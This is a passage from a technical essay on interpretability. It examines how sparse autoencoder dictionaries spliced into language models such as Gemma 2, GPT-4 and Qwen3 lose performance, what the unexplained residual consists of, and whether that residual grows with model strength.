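Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to repair the spliced model by fine-tuning the language model around an unchanged dictionary. They trained small corrections to the model's weights so that its predictions with the dictionary came closer to those of the original model. On Gemma 2 models of several sizes, with dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*, this removed between 30% and 55% of the prediction error that splicing had added, after training on only 15 million tokens. It also improved the spliced model's overall performance on three benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats popular misconceptions).

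This bears on the location claim because, in the experiments with *Gemma Scope*, the researchers changed only the layers after the dictionary, which received the same reconstructions as before. If adjusting those layers could recover up to half of the lost performance, part of the original loss probably came from how they handled an unfamiliar input, not from information missing from the reconstruction. This isn't certain, since the adjusted layers may have learned to guess some of the missing information.

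Chen and colleagues also found that most of the improvement came on tokens where the spliced model already had a low loss. This resembles repairing the common tokens in the invented example more than the hard ones. Such a repair could raise a model's compute-equivalent considerably while restoring little of what distinguishes it from a weaker model. The better benchmark scores suggest that the benefit went beyond trivial predictions, but without a matched weaker model for comparison, we can't tell whether it restored the stronger model's advantage.

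Their experiments also show that the comparison becomes impractical when a researcher splices in dictionaries at many layers at once. Splicing in five raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B to almost 10 nats, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. No functioning language model is weak enough to match that. Fine-tuning lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven dictionaries. With three, it lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is below the loss with a single dictionary before fine-tuning. A matched-model test of several layers might therefore be possible after fine-tuning, but it would test the fine-tuned model, which differs somewhat from the one the researcher wanted to understand.

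Standard evaluations of dictionaries don't fill this gap. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures, including how well single latents match known concepts and whether a language model can describe them. Another measure, loss recovered, uses a deleted activation as its baseline, not a weaker model. The suite includes MMLU questions, but uses them to check that a model keeps its other knowledge when researchers suppress latents related to biology. *SAEBench* also found that better reconstruction doesn't reliably make a dictionary more useful. The Matryoshka design, for example, was slightly worse than others on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. So a small increase in loss after splicing can obscure changes in a model's abilities, and it also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary's features are useful.

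### Judging a dictionary on a narrow task

In the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Arthur Conmy gave two reasons for being less worried by the 98% threshold. One was that performance across all text, which average loss measures, becomes irrelevant if researchers judge dictionaries by how well they explain specific, narrow tasks.

Greenblatt agreed with the principle, which also underlies his example of interview-level programming problems. If an explanation preserves 80% of GPT-4's score on a task where GPT-3.5 scores half as well as GPT-4, it must include something that GPT-3.5 lacks, regardless of the loss on web text. But he expected tasks to be sensitive, which would make keeping 80% of a task score much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text. Most earlier results were about loss, often on a narrow selection of web text, rather than about preserving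 a task score. He thought some tasks might be easier, for example because humans can do them as well as the models can, although there would also be less data to work with.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) examines one such task. In sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul threw the ball to", the natural next word is "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small does this well, and earlier research had identified which of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, are involved. On average, the log-probability of the right name was about 3.3 higher than that of the wrong one, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely.

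They ran two tests on groups of these attention heads. To test sufficiency, they replaced the heads' outputs with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the 3.3 remained. To test necessity, they kept the unexplained residual and replaced the reconstruction with the average activation. If the model can still tell the names apart after that, the residual must contain some of the information it uses. Running both tests also helps reveal an ability that needs the reconstruction and the residual together, because the model would then fail when either one was removed.

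For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand. They computed each vector by averaging the activations over all sentences with a particular name in a particular role, or with the names in a particular order, and subtracting the overall average. They then reconstructed each activation as the sum of the overall average and three of these vectors. The reconstructions were sufficient and necessary for the task, so a sparse description of what the heads were doing did exist.

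SAEs trained only on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on OpenWebText did not. The researchers suspected that the general text was a poorer fit for this task. Someone examining a whole model would normally have a dictionary trained on general text. The result therefore weakens Conmy's first reply in practice, because such a dictionary can miss what a model needs for a simple task even when a good sparse description exists.

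The result is limited evidence about today's dictionaries because these two tests used an older ReLU design. Newer designs did much better in a related experiment, in which the researchers edited the names inside the model's activations, but those dictionaries had also learned from the task's own sentences. The score is also stricter than accuracy. If only half of the 3.3 remained, the right name would still be about five times as likely as the wrong one, so the model would usually answer correctly. The experiment also included no weaker model, so it can't show that the general dictionaries missed this ability because it was advanced, and choosing between two names is hardly an advanced skill.

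Another interpretability researcher has objected to narrow tests because almost any method can reconstruct the activations perfectly if the set of texts is small enough, and the resulting "features" may explain nothing about how the model behaves on a new prompt. This researcher considers good reconstruction across all kinds of text a minimum requirement, because a capable model probably reuses general procedures for many tasks. A second researcher doubted that premise and thought it plausible that the strongest models get their abilities from a huge number of crude rules of thumb, but acknowledged that neither side could easily prove its case. If the strongest models do work that way, an explanation of one task could be sound without extending to others.

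For the location claim, it seems best to train the dictionary on general text and test it on narrow tasks that the stronger model can do and the matched weaker one can't. Training on general text prevents a dictionary from succeeding merely because its training text was tailored to the task, and testing on narrow tasks avoids penalising it for losses on text unrelated to those abilities.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

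Conmy's other reply was that the abilities that matter for safety may appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next. If so, splicing a dictionary into the newer model could reduce its average performance a lot, perhaps by more than the whole gap between the generations, without removing the dangerous ability. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would make much difference.

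An ability can appear abruptly because it requires many correct steps in a row. If a task takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it in 54%. The ability seems to arrive suddenly although each step improves only gradually. It would disappear just as suddenly if splicing lowered the model's accuracy per step from 97% back to 90%. Greenblatt expected tasks in general to be this sensitive, and the sensitivity makes Conmy's reply unconvincing for abilities that appear abruptly for this reason.

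The reply works better for an ability that depends on a new mechanism. If the dictionary contains the features that the mechanism uses, the ability could survive a large rise in loss elsewhere. But the ability's abrupt appearance doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains those features, and Olah expected dictionaries to miss features that are rare in the training text.

The change in average loss also doesn't show whether a rare ability survived the splice. An ability that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0005 nats. If a splice destroyed that ability and harmed nothing else, the surviving share would still be more than 99%. The ability could also remain intact under a splice that raises the average loss by 0.106 nats, enough to cancel the whole gap in the invented example.

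## Finding out what the unexplained part consists of

A spliced model can do badly on a task even when its dictionary contains every feature the task needs. The dictionary may rebuild those features inaccurately, or the later layers may process the rebuilt activation poorly. In both cases an auditor could still read the features, and would miss the ability only if the dictionary had no features for it. It therefore matters what the unexplained residual contains.

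### Four explanations for the damage

The simplest explanation is that the dictionary is too short and leaves out the rarer features, as Olah suspected. If so, a longer dictionary should do less damage, and a second dictionary trained on the unexplained residual should yield recognisable new features.

It is also possible that part of the activation doesn't fit any sparse list. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle, which a dictionary can only approximate by giving each latent a short arc. Other information is present on every token. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in its passage takes up about 20 dimensions, so a dictionary would need about 20 active latents to rebuild it exactly, in addition to those representing the text. Anders also suggested that dictionaries might systematically miss a dense part of the signal.

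Encoder errors are another candidate. The dictionary may contain the right directions, while the encoder selects the wrong ones or gets their strengths wrong.

The last explanation is that reconstructions are unusual inputs. The later layers were trained only on real activations, so a reconstruction may disrupt their calculations even if it contains all the information they need.

| Explanation | What should reduce the damage |
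|---|---|
| Missing features | A longer dictionary |
| Structure that no sparse list fits | More active latents, or a different kind of dictionary |
| Encoder errors | A better choice of latents and strengths, with the same directions |
| Unusual inputs | Training the later layers on reconstructions |

The unexplained residual would contain knowledge absent from the dictionary only if the dictionary is missing features or the model has structure that no sparse list fits. An encoder error can push part of a feature's signal into the residual on some tokens, but the feature is still in the dictionary. If unusual inputs caused the loss of ability, the residual may not contain that ability.

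Engels and colleagues write the unexplained residual as a sum of three parts:

e = features not yet learned + dense part + errors in the learned features

The dense part is whatever doesn't fit a sparse list, including noise. The breakdown has no term for damage from unusual inputs, because that damage arises in the layers after the splice.

### Predicting the error from the activation

To find out how large these parts are, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the unexplained residual from the original activation using linear probes, which multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. They tested 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the probes on 150,000 activations and checking them on another 97,000.

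One probe predicted only the squared size of the error on each token. It explained more than 90% of the variation according to the paper's summary, and between 70% and 95% across the individual dictionaries. Simpler predictors, such as the token itself, the size of the activation or the model's loss, did much worse except in the first few layers, where the token did better than the probe. Since loss was a poor predictor, the dictionaries' largest errors don't simply fall on the tokens where the model's loss is highest. The location claim concerns the tokens where a stronger model beats a weaker one, so this result doesn't test it.

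A small example shows why such a probe can work. Suppose a dictionary misses two features at right angles, the first with a strength of 3 whenever it is active and the second with a strength of 2. The squared error is 9 when only the first is active, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. A probe whose weights are three times the first direction plus twice the second gives exactly these values. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less exact, but a dictionary that mostly missed ordinary features should still produce errors of predictable size.

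Engels and colleagues favour this explanation. However, the probe could also succeed if dictionaries did badly on whole kinds of text, such as computer code, for some other reason. The probe could detect from the activation that the text was code and predict a large error.

Another probe predicted the error vector itself, using a matrix B chosen so that Bx came as close as possible to e. It explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72%. Shrinkage, the tendency of some dictionaries to make every strength too small, doesn't account for this. The reconstructions in *Gemma Scope* are about 10% too short. If the probe were only correcting their length, its prediction would point almost exactly along the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5 (1 means the same direction).

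Engels and colleagues call the predictable part (Bx) the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They expect missing features to appear mainly in the linear error, because a linear probe can easily pick out a feature that has its own direction. Inaccuracies in the learned features should appear mainly in the nonlinear error, because the encoder switches latents on and off abruptly.

They tested this reasoning on artificial activations with known features, built from a real dictionary's reconstructions. When they added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, their estimate of the dense part rose almost perfectly with the noise. When they instead added noise to the dictionary's output to imitate inaccurate features, their estimate of those inaccuracies rose nearly as reliably. The method did not work as expected on activations made from random directions, so the split depends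 on assumptions about how real features are arranged.

The probe also has access to the original activation, while the later layers of a spliced model receive only the reconstruction. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that those layers could recover the missing part.

### What a longer dictionary would remove

Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different lengths for Gemma 2 9B on the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error on that token well. Larger dictionaries therefore mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, though somewhat better than small ones do. If added latents only filled in rare features, we might instead expect large improvements on the few tokens where those features occur and little change elsewhere. Engels and colleagues also split the error on each token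 into a linear and a nonlinear part. As the dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank and the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant.

For dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve, where W is the number of latents:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

They put the nonlinear error at about 0.122 whatever the number of latents. The total can therefore be divided into a part that shrinks, which they attribute to missing features, and two parts that don't:

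| Latents | Missing features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.256 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.220 |
| 10 million | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.202 |

The last row is an extrapolation. Halving the part that shrinks takes about nine times as many latents, and at a million latents this part is only 15% of the unexplained variance. If the curve is right, adding latents will never remove the other 85% while only about 60 are active at once. Gao and colleagues found a similar floor for GPT-4.

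Missing features could still be important even if they add little to FVU. FVU is an average over tokens, so a feature that appears on one token in ten million adds almost nothing to it. Olah's dark matter could include an enormous number of such features and still be a small share of the variance. The curve measures how much of the activation is missing, not how many facts or abilities are missing.

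The formula also makes the floor look more certain than it is. Engels and colleagues found a roughly constant nonlinear error in the middle layers they studied most closely, but in other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. It also fell when more latents were active. So some of the floor may come from limiting the number of active latents, rather than from a fixed quantity of material that dictionaries can't represent.

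Larger dictionaries may also use their extra latents inefficiently. One theoretical analysis found conditions under which a dictionary divides a few curved or multi-dimensional features ever more finely, and so learns far fewer features than it has latents. It is not yet known whether real dictionaries do this. If they do, adding latents would be a poor way to capture rare knowledge, even when a sparse dictionary could in principle represent it.

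### Whether the nonlinear error matters

Engels and colleagues tested whether the later layers use the nonlinear error by adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and splicing the result into Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more than expected. The later layers are therefore sensitive to the nonlinear error rather than ignoring it as noise.

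This doesn't mean that the nonlinear error contains knowledge. If a dictionary makes a feature too strong, the residual includes a correction for the excess. Adding the correction back will lower the loss, even though the dictionary already has an entry for the feature.

Engels and colleagues also took a 16,000-latent dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size, and trained a new dictionary on each error. The new dictionary for the linear error left about 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points easier to interpret, as measured by how well a language model could use a written description of a latent to predict where it would be active. Both differences suggest that the linear error contains more unlearned features, but the differences are small. Since the new dictionary explained less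 than half of the linear error, most of that error isn't made up of features that another round of training would easily find.

One test for encoder errors replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks latents one at a time for each activation. It kept the same dictionary directions and number of active latents. The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so encoder errors seem to explain little of the total error. The test doesn't rule out inaccurate directions, since it didn't change them. It may also have missed some encoder errors, because picking latents one at a time may not find the best combination.

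Reconstructions of earlier parts of the network contain some of the missing information. Engels and colleagues could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the whole error, from the dictionaries for the previous layer and for the attention and MLP blocks. A researcher tracing a computation through several layers could use this to explain part of the error at one of them, but about nine tenths would remain unexplained. The nonlinear part could plausibly come from inaccurate directions, from structure that no sparse list fits, or from both.

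### A dominant direction that hides the rest

These measurements assume that FVU is a fair guide to how much a dictionary misses. For some models it isn't. In many transformers, a few tokens have extremely large activations, which can place nearly all of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan show how this distorts the score. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then:

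total FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU of everything else)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%. The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so their first term is close to zero. They miss 33% of the variance outside that direction, but this adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, to the total. The dictionaries therefore appear to explain 99.96% of the variance, and this usual score understates their error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about 890.

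The dominant direction also uses up much of the dictionary's capacity. On tokens with very large activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents help reconstruct it, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation. Delisle and Tan fixed this by letting the direction bypass the dictionary, as in the Pythia variant described earlier. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the dominant direction fell from 33% to 22%, and the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats.

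So 44% of the splice cost in this model came from poor use of the dictionary's capacity, and a simple design change removed it. Counting that share as knowledge that dictionaries can't represent would have been wrong. But the same change removed only 3% to 11% of the splice cost in most of the other models tested, and even the improved Qwen dictionary misses more than a fifth of the variance outside the dominant direction.

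The problem hardly affects the results of Engels and colleagues, because in the public dictionaries they used, the error outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% larger than the usual score. It matters more for comparisons between models, because a dictionary for a model with a very dominant direction can have a much lower FVU than a dictionary for another model and still miss more of the activation outside that direction.

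### Comparing the error with random noise

If splicing did more harm than the size of the error could explain, unusual inputs would be a plausible cause. In 2024, an interpretability researcher reported such a result for GPT-2 small. The researcher replaced each activation with either the dictionary's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much.

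Several simple explanations failed. Changing only the length of the activation to match the reconstruction did almost no harm, so the harm came from the direction of the error. The gap remained when the researcher changed a single token, so it didn't depend on errors building up across the passage. It was also unrelated to how common a token was. Results varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, but others were far worse.

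The researcher recognised that random points might be too easy a comparison. If an activation has 1,000 dimensions and the later layers use only 500 of them, a random error puts, on average, half of its squared size into dimensions that don't matter. An error of the same size confined to the 500 used dimensions would do about twice as much damage, assuming damage is proportional to squared size. A dictionary's error could therefore seem unusually harmful merely because it lies in directions that the model uses.

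Later experiments support this explanation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared the dictionary's errors with an improved baseline and found that their effect was no longer abnormally large. Engels and colleagues describe this baseline as a change in the direction of the difference between two random activations, and report that Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that the abnormality disappeared when they used it.

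The corrected comparison leaves little reason to think that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful for their size. But it suggests that dictionaries lose something the model uses, since their errors do about as much harm as real differences between activations. This is consistent with either missing features or inaccurate versions of features the dictionary already has. Noise based on differences between real activations would also be a fairer control when researchers compare a spliced model with a weaker one token by token.

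Unusual inputs may still contribute. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by adding up latents. Real activations sit on plateaus, where a small change hardly affects the model's output. The artificial ones had no plateaus, even when the researchers matched several statistical properties of the latents in real activations. If reconstructions also lack plateaus, small inaccuracies in them may affect the output more than they otherwise would. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the artificial activations weren't reconstructions of particular real ones.

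### Repairing the damage

Researchers can reduce the splice cost by changing either the model or the dictionary so that the two work better together. Chen and colleagues changed the model by adding low-rank adapters, the small corrections described earlier. These removed 30% to 55% of the splice cost in their main experiments on Gemma 2.

An adapter on only the first layer after the dictionary achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting every later layer. The fault can't be very complicated if changing one layer repairs so much of it. The repair also brought the activations in later layers slightly closer to those of the original model, so the adapted model didn't reach the right predictions through entirely different computations. However, the loss increased on 37% of tokens.

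Benchmark scores recovered less than average loss did. Splicing lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on the MMLU exam questions from 49.3% to 44.2%, and the adapters raised it to 45.8%, recovering about 31% of the drop. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 70.0% to 64.2% and recovered to 65.7%, or about 26% of the drop. Some of the 2B model's gain may have nothing to do with repairing the splice, because with the adapters but no dictionary it scored 50.0%, slightly higher than the original. These differences are only one or two standard errors, though, and without a dictionary the adapters lowered the 9B model's score.

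End-to-end training changes the dictionary instead. Braun and colleagues proposed training a dictionary to preserve the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence, rather than to rebuild activations. Such a dictionary can leave out large differences that don't affect the output and capture small ones that do. Karvonen proposed a version that needs less compute, in which a dictionary is trained in the usual way and then briefly fine-tuned on the KL divergence.

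Chen and colleagues compared end-to-end training with their adapters on two models, using dictionaries with 64 active latents. The approximate splice costs in this table, in nats, come from subtracting the original model's loss from the lowest losses they list for each method:

| Model | Usual dictionary | End-to-end dictionary | Usual dictionary with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
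| Llama 3.2 1B | more than 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

End-to-end training removed roughly a fifth of the loss added by splicing in the dictionary's reconstructions for Gemma 2 2B, and at least a third for Llama 3.2 1B. The adapters removed 35% to 40% for Gemma and at least 16% for Llama. The end-to-end dictionaries may still have been improving when Chen and colleagues stopped training them after more than a week. For this comparison they also adapted layers before the dictionary, which could make the activations themselves easier to reconstruct, so these figures don't measure how much adapting only the later layers would help with an unchanged reconstruction.

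End-to-end training can produce a dictionary that preserves more of what the model needs with equally few active latents, so some of the performance usually lost in splicing can be avoided without reducing sparsity. The dictionary may include new information, or it may present the same information in a form that the later layers handle better. Chen and colleagues also mention Braun and colleagues' concern that training on predictions could lead the spliced model to reach the right output through different calculations. Such a dictionary would score well but be a poor guide to how the original model works.

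### Recovered or relearned

Chen and colleagues' main experiments on Gemma 2 are better suited to finding out what the reconstruction contains, because they left the dictionary and the earlier layers unchanged.

The dictionary may have captured the information behind the recovered performance but slightly distorted it. For example, if it made a feature 10% too weak, an adapter could learn to strengthen that feature, and the same correction would work on any text containing it. This would be evidence that unusual inputs or encoder errors caused the damage, and an auditor could still find the relevant features in the dictionary.

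Alternatively, the adapter may have learned a substitute for what was missing. Suppose the early layers recognise the name of a city and add the country it belongs to, and the dictionary keeps the city but loses the country. The adapter could relearn during its training which country each city is in. The predictions would then improve even though the dictionary still lacked the original model's representation of the country.

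Relearning can't explain the recovery of very rare knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained their adapters on 15 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. A name that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 14% chance of appearing in that much text. But an adapter could see common associations thousands of times, so it could relearn them. Most of the improvement came on tokens where the spliced model already had a low loss, and for these either explanation is possible. An adapter on a single layer produced most of the improvement, which points towards a simple distortion, but a single layer can also learn common associations.

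Researchers could separate the two possibilities by withholding a subject, such as chemistry, from the adapter's training text. They would then measure how much the adapter reduces the loss added by the splice, both on chemistry and on other subjects. They would also train a second adapter with chemistry included, in case chemistry is harder to repair. If both adapters helped equally on chemistry, the repair would be a general correction of distorted features. If only the adapter trained on chemistry helped there, it would have relearned the subject.

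Another useful control would measure how well an adapter can replace information that is certainly missing. Researchers could delete a known set of latents from the reconstruction, train an adapter in the same way and see how much of the added damage it removed. If it removed 40%, the recovery that Chen and colleagues found would be weak evidence that the information had survived in the reconstruction. If it removed only 5%, relearning would probably not explain most of their result. To bear on the location claim, both controls should use tasks on which the stronger model beats its matched weaker one.

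## Testing whether the unexplained part grows with model strength

Repair experiments examine one model at a time, but the location claim also predicts a pattern across models. If the abilities that a stronger model adds are in the unexplained residual, its activations should be harder to reconstruct than a weaker model's when both dictionaries have the same number of latents, the same number active on each token and the same amount of training. The gap in reconstruction between the two models should also persist as both dictionaries grow.

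Comparing the unexplained part across models of different strength shows whether reconstruction gets harder as models improve, and whether larger dictionaries can make up for this. It can't settle whether dictionaries miss what makes stronger models stronger. The unexplained part might grow only because a stronger model has richer activations, so that its dictionary loses a little of everything. It might also fail to grow even though the dictionary misses an important ability, because such an ability can account for very little of the variance.

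### Larger models in the GPT-4 family

The cleanest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who also trained dictionaries on the smaller models in GPT-4's family. With the number of active latents fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same reconstruction error. Their error also fell more slowly as latents were added, as shown by a worse scaling exponent.

If the larger model has a worse exponent, the gap between the two models widens as latents are added. Suppose the error falls as n^(−0.20) for a smaller model and as n^(−0.16) for a larger one, where n is the number of latents, and both start from the same error. With 100 times as many latents, the smaller model's error falls to 40% of its starting value and the larger model's to 48%. The larger model needs about 316 times as many latents to reach 40%.

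Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing errors across dictionaries of different lengths is not entirely fair, because a longer dictionary has more ways to describe an activation. Choosing 32 latents out of 131,072 can convey up to 426 bits of information, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey up to 650. So when a larger model needs a longer dictionary to match a smaller model's error, its activations are also being described less compactly, and the matching errors understate the difference between the two models.

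However, the larger models may just have needed more active latents. If their activations combine more features at once, a limit of 32 would cut off more of those features. The comparison also used reconstruction error, so it doesn't show that larger models lose more of their performance when reconstructions replace their activations.

### Whether the floor rises with strength

For GPT-4 itself, Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to dictionaries with different numbers of latents n and active latents k:

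L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ log k + β₂ log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets longer, while the second depends only on k and is therefore the floor. The constants are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. If the logarithms are natural, the formula becomes 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.20 for 32 active latents and 2.56·n^(−0.250) + 0.17 for 256. This table applies it to two lengths of dictionary:

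| Active latents | Total latents | Shrinking part | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 131,072 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 16.8 million | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Using eight times as many active latents lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary 128 times larger, but it hardly changes the error floor.

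This fit covers only GPT-4, so it can't show whether stronger models have higher floors. Fits to weaker models don't suggest that they do. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) estimate that dictionaries with 32 active latents can explain at most 76% of the variance for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives a floor of 0.24, higher than GPT-4's 0.20. With about 60 active latents, GPT-4's formula gives a floor of 0.19, almost the same as the 0.186 that Engels and colleagues found for Gemma 2 9B.

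These floors are extrapolations from different layers, texts and training recipes, so small differences between them mean little. The best dictionary in Koriagin and colleagues' main experiments explained only 72% of the variance, some way short of the estimated ceiling. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits an extended version of Gao and colleagues' formula to dictionaries with between 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The fitted constants put the floor at only 0.08 for 32 active latents, but they also imply that lengthening the whole dictionary barely reduces the error, so a fit over such a narrow range can't reliably separate the shrinking part of the error from the floor.

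### Why rare features go missing first

A dictionary learns by reducing its average error. Suppose two features are equally strong when active, but one occurs on one token in 100 and the other on one token in a million. A latent for the first removes 10,000 times as much error as a latent for the second.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a simple model. They treat training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature, and minimise

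p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the error that remains when the feature is active. If one latent is enough for each feature, the best dictionary with N latents learns only the N most common features. This agrees with the results of Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were more likely to include features for chemical elements and cities that occurred more often.

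The training text also limits which features a dictionary can learn. Koriagin and colleagues note that a feature occurring with probability p on each token has probability (1 − p)^U of being absent from U independent tokens. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 40 million. A sample of 1.28 billion tokens will almost certainly include it, but only about 13 times. Training repeatedly on the same sample gives the dictionary more chances to learn the features in that sample, but doesn't add missing ones. The calculation is only a guide because activations from the same passage aren't independent.

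Stronger models add rare, specialised knowledge, among other things, so more of their features should fall below the cut-off of any given dictionary. This could also explain the worse exponent in the GPT-4 family. In Michaud and colleagues' model, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+s)), the error from unlearned features falls as N^(−s). A model with a longer tail of rare features has a smaller s, so its error falls more slowly as its dictionary grows.

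The argument is much weaker for skills that a stronger model uses on many tokens, such as tracking who is speaking in a story, because the features behind those skills may be common enough for a short dictionary to learn.

A feature's rarity also depends on the text, so one that is rare on the general web may be common in computer code. Koriagin and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on Python, general web text and mathematical text for Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32,000 latents and 32 active. On other text of the same kind, the Python dictionary explained 71.6% of the variance, the web dictionary 68.0% and the mathematical dictionary 66.7%. Specialised text therefore isn't always harder to reconstruct once a dictionary has trained on it. But training such a dictionary only helps if the researcher already knows which subjects matter.

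### How curved features could use up latents

A larger dictionary may use its extra latents to refine common features instead of learning rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle. With more latents, the dictionary divided the circle into shorter arcs, and each division reduced the training loss slightly. If a curved feature like this is common, refining it many times can reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature.

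Whether this becomes a serious problem depends on two rates. Suppose the error on each curved feature falls as n^(−t) when the feature receives n latents, while s describes the tail of rare features as before. The number of features the dictionary learns then grows in proportion to its length N if t is larger than s, but only as N^((1+t)/(1+s)) if t is smaller. With s = 0.5 and t = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times longer learns only about 5.4 times as many features.

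Even one curved feature can make a dictionary miss many others. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed just one latent. When t was much smaller than s, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the curved feature.

Nobody knows the values of s and t for real language models. The number of latents a feature absorbs depends heavily on its shape, and some of the artificial shapes Michaud and colleagues tried could absorb thousands. But when the strength of the feature varied as well as its position on the curve, the dictionaries soon stopped dividing it into more latents. Michaud and colleagues think this case could be more realistic. If it is, curved features may not be a problem in practice.

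If real models have such features, the error falls as N^(−t), so more intricate curves could also give larger models a worse exponent. The exponent alone therefore doesn't show what a dictionary is missing. With a long tail of rare features, most of the remaining error comes from knowledge the dictionary lacks, whereas with curved features, much of it comes from rough approximations of common features the dictionary already contains, although these still crowd out rare features.

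### Evidence from other model families

In a newer comparison within one model family, Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,000 latents on 1.28 billion tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using layers near the middle of each model. The dictionaries explained up to 79.6% of the variance for the smallest model but only 74.3% for the largest. The unexplained share was thus about a quarter larger for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-1.7B, which is the direction the location claim predicts.

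Too little training probably doesn't explain the gap between the Qwen models. On Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a dictionary's training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, with its length unchanged, improved explained variance by less than 0.1 percentage points. The number of active latents could explain the gap. Raising that number from 32 to about 100 on Llama, while also changing the dictionary's design, increased explained variance from 68.1% to 76.3%. That increase is larger than the gap between the Qwen models, so the gap might disappear if the larger model's dictionary could use more latents at once. The choice of layer also matters, since explained variance ranged from 68.1% to 71.3% across three layers of Llama. Koriagin and colleagues tested the Qwen models with only one dictionary length, so their results don't show whether the gap would persist with longer dictionaries.

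*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite trend. Reconstruction improved with model size across public dictionaries for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. But the latents in the Gemma dictionary were active about 100 times as often as those in the Pythia dictionary, and Sun and colleagues attribute the better reconstruction to this difference. The Gemma dictionary also had twice as many latents as either of the others. They also measured raw squared error, which depends on how large each model's activations are. The result is therefore poor evidence that stronger models are easier to reconstruct.

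### When the larger model's dictionary needs more training

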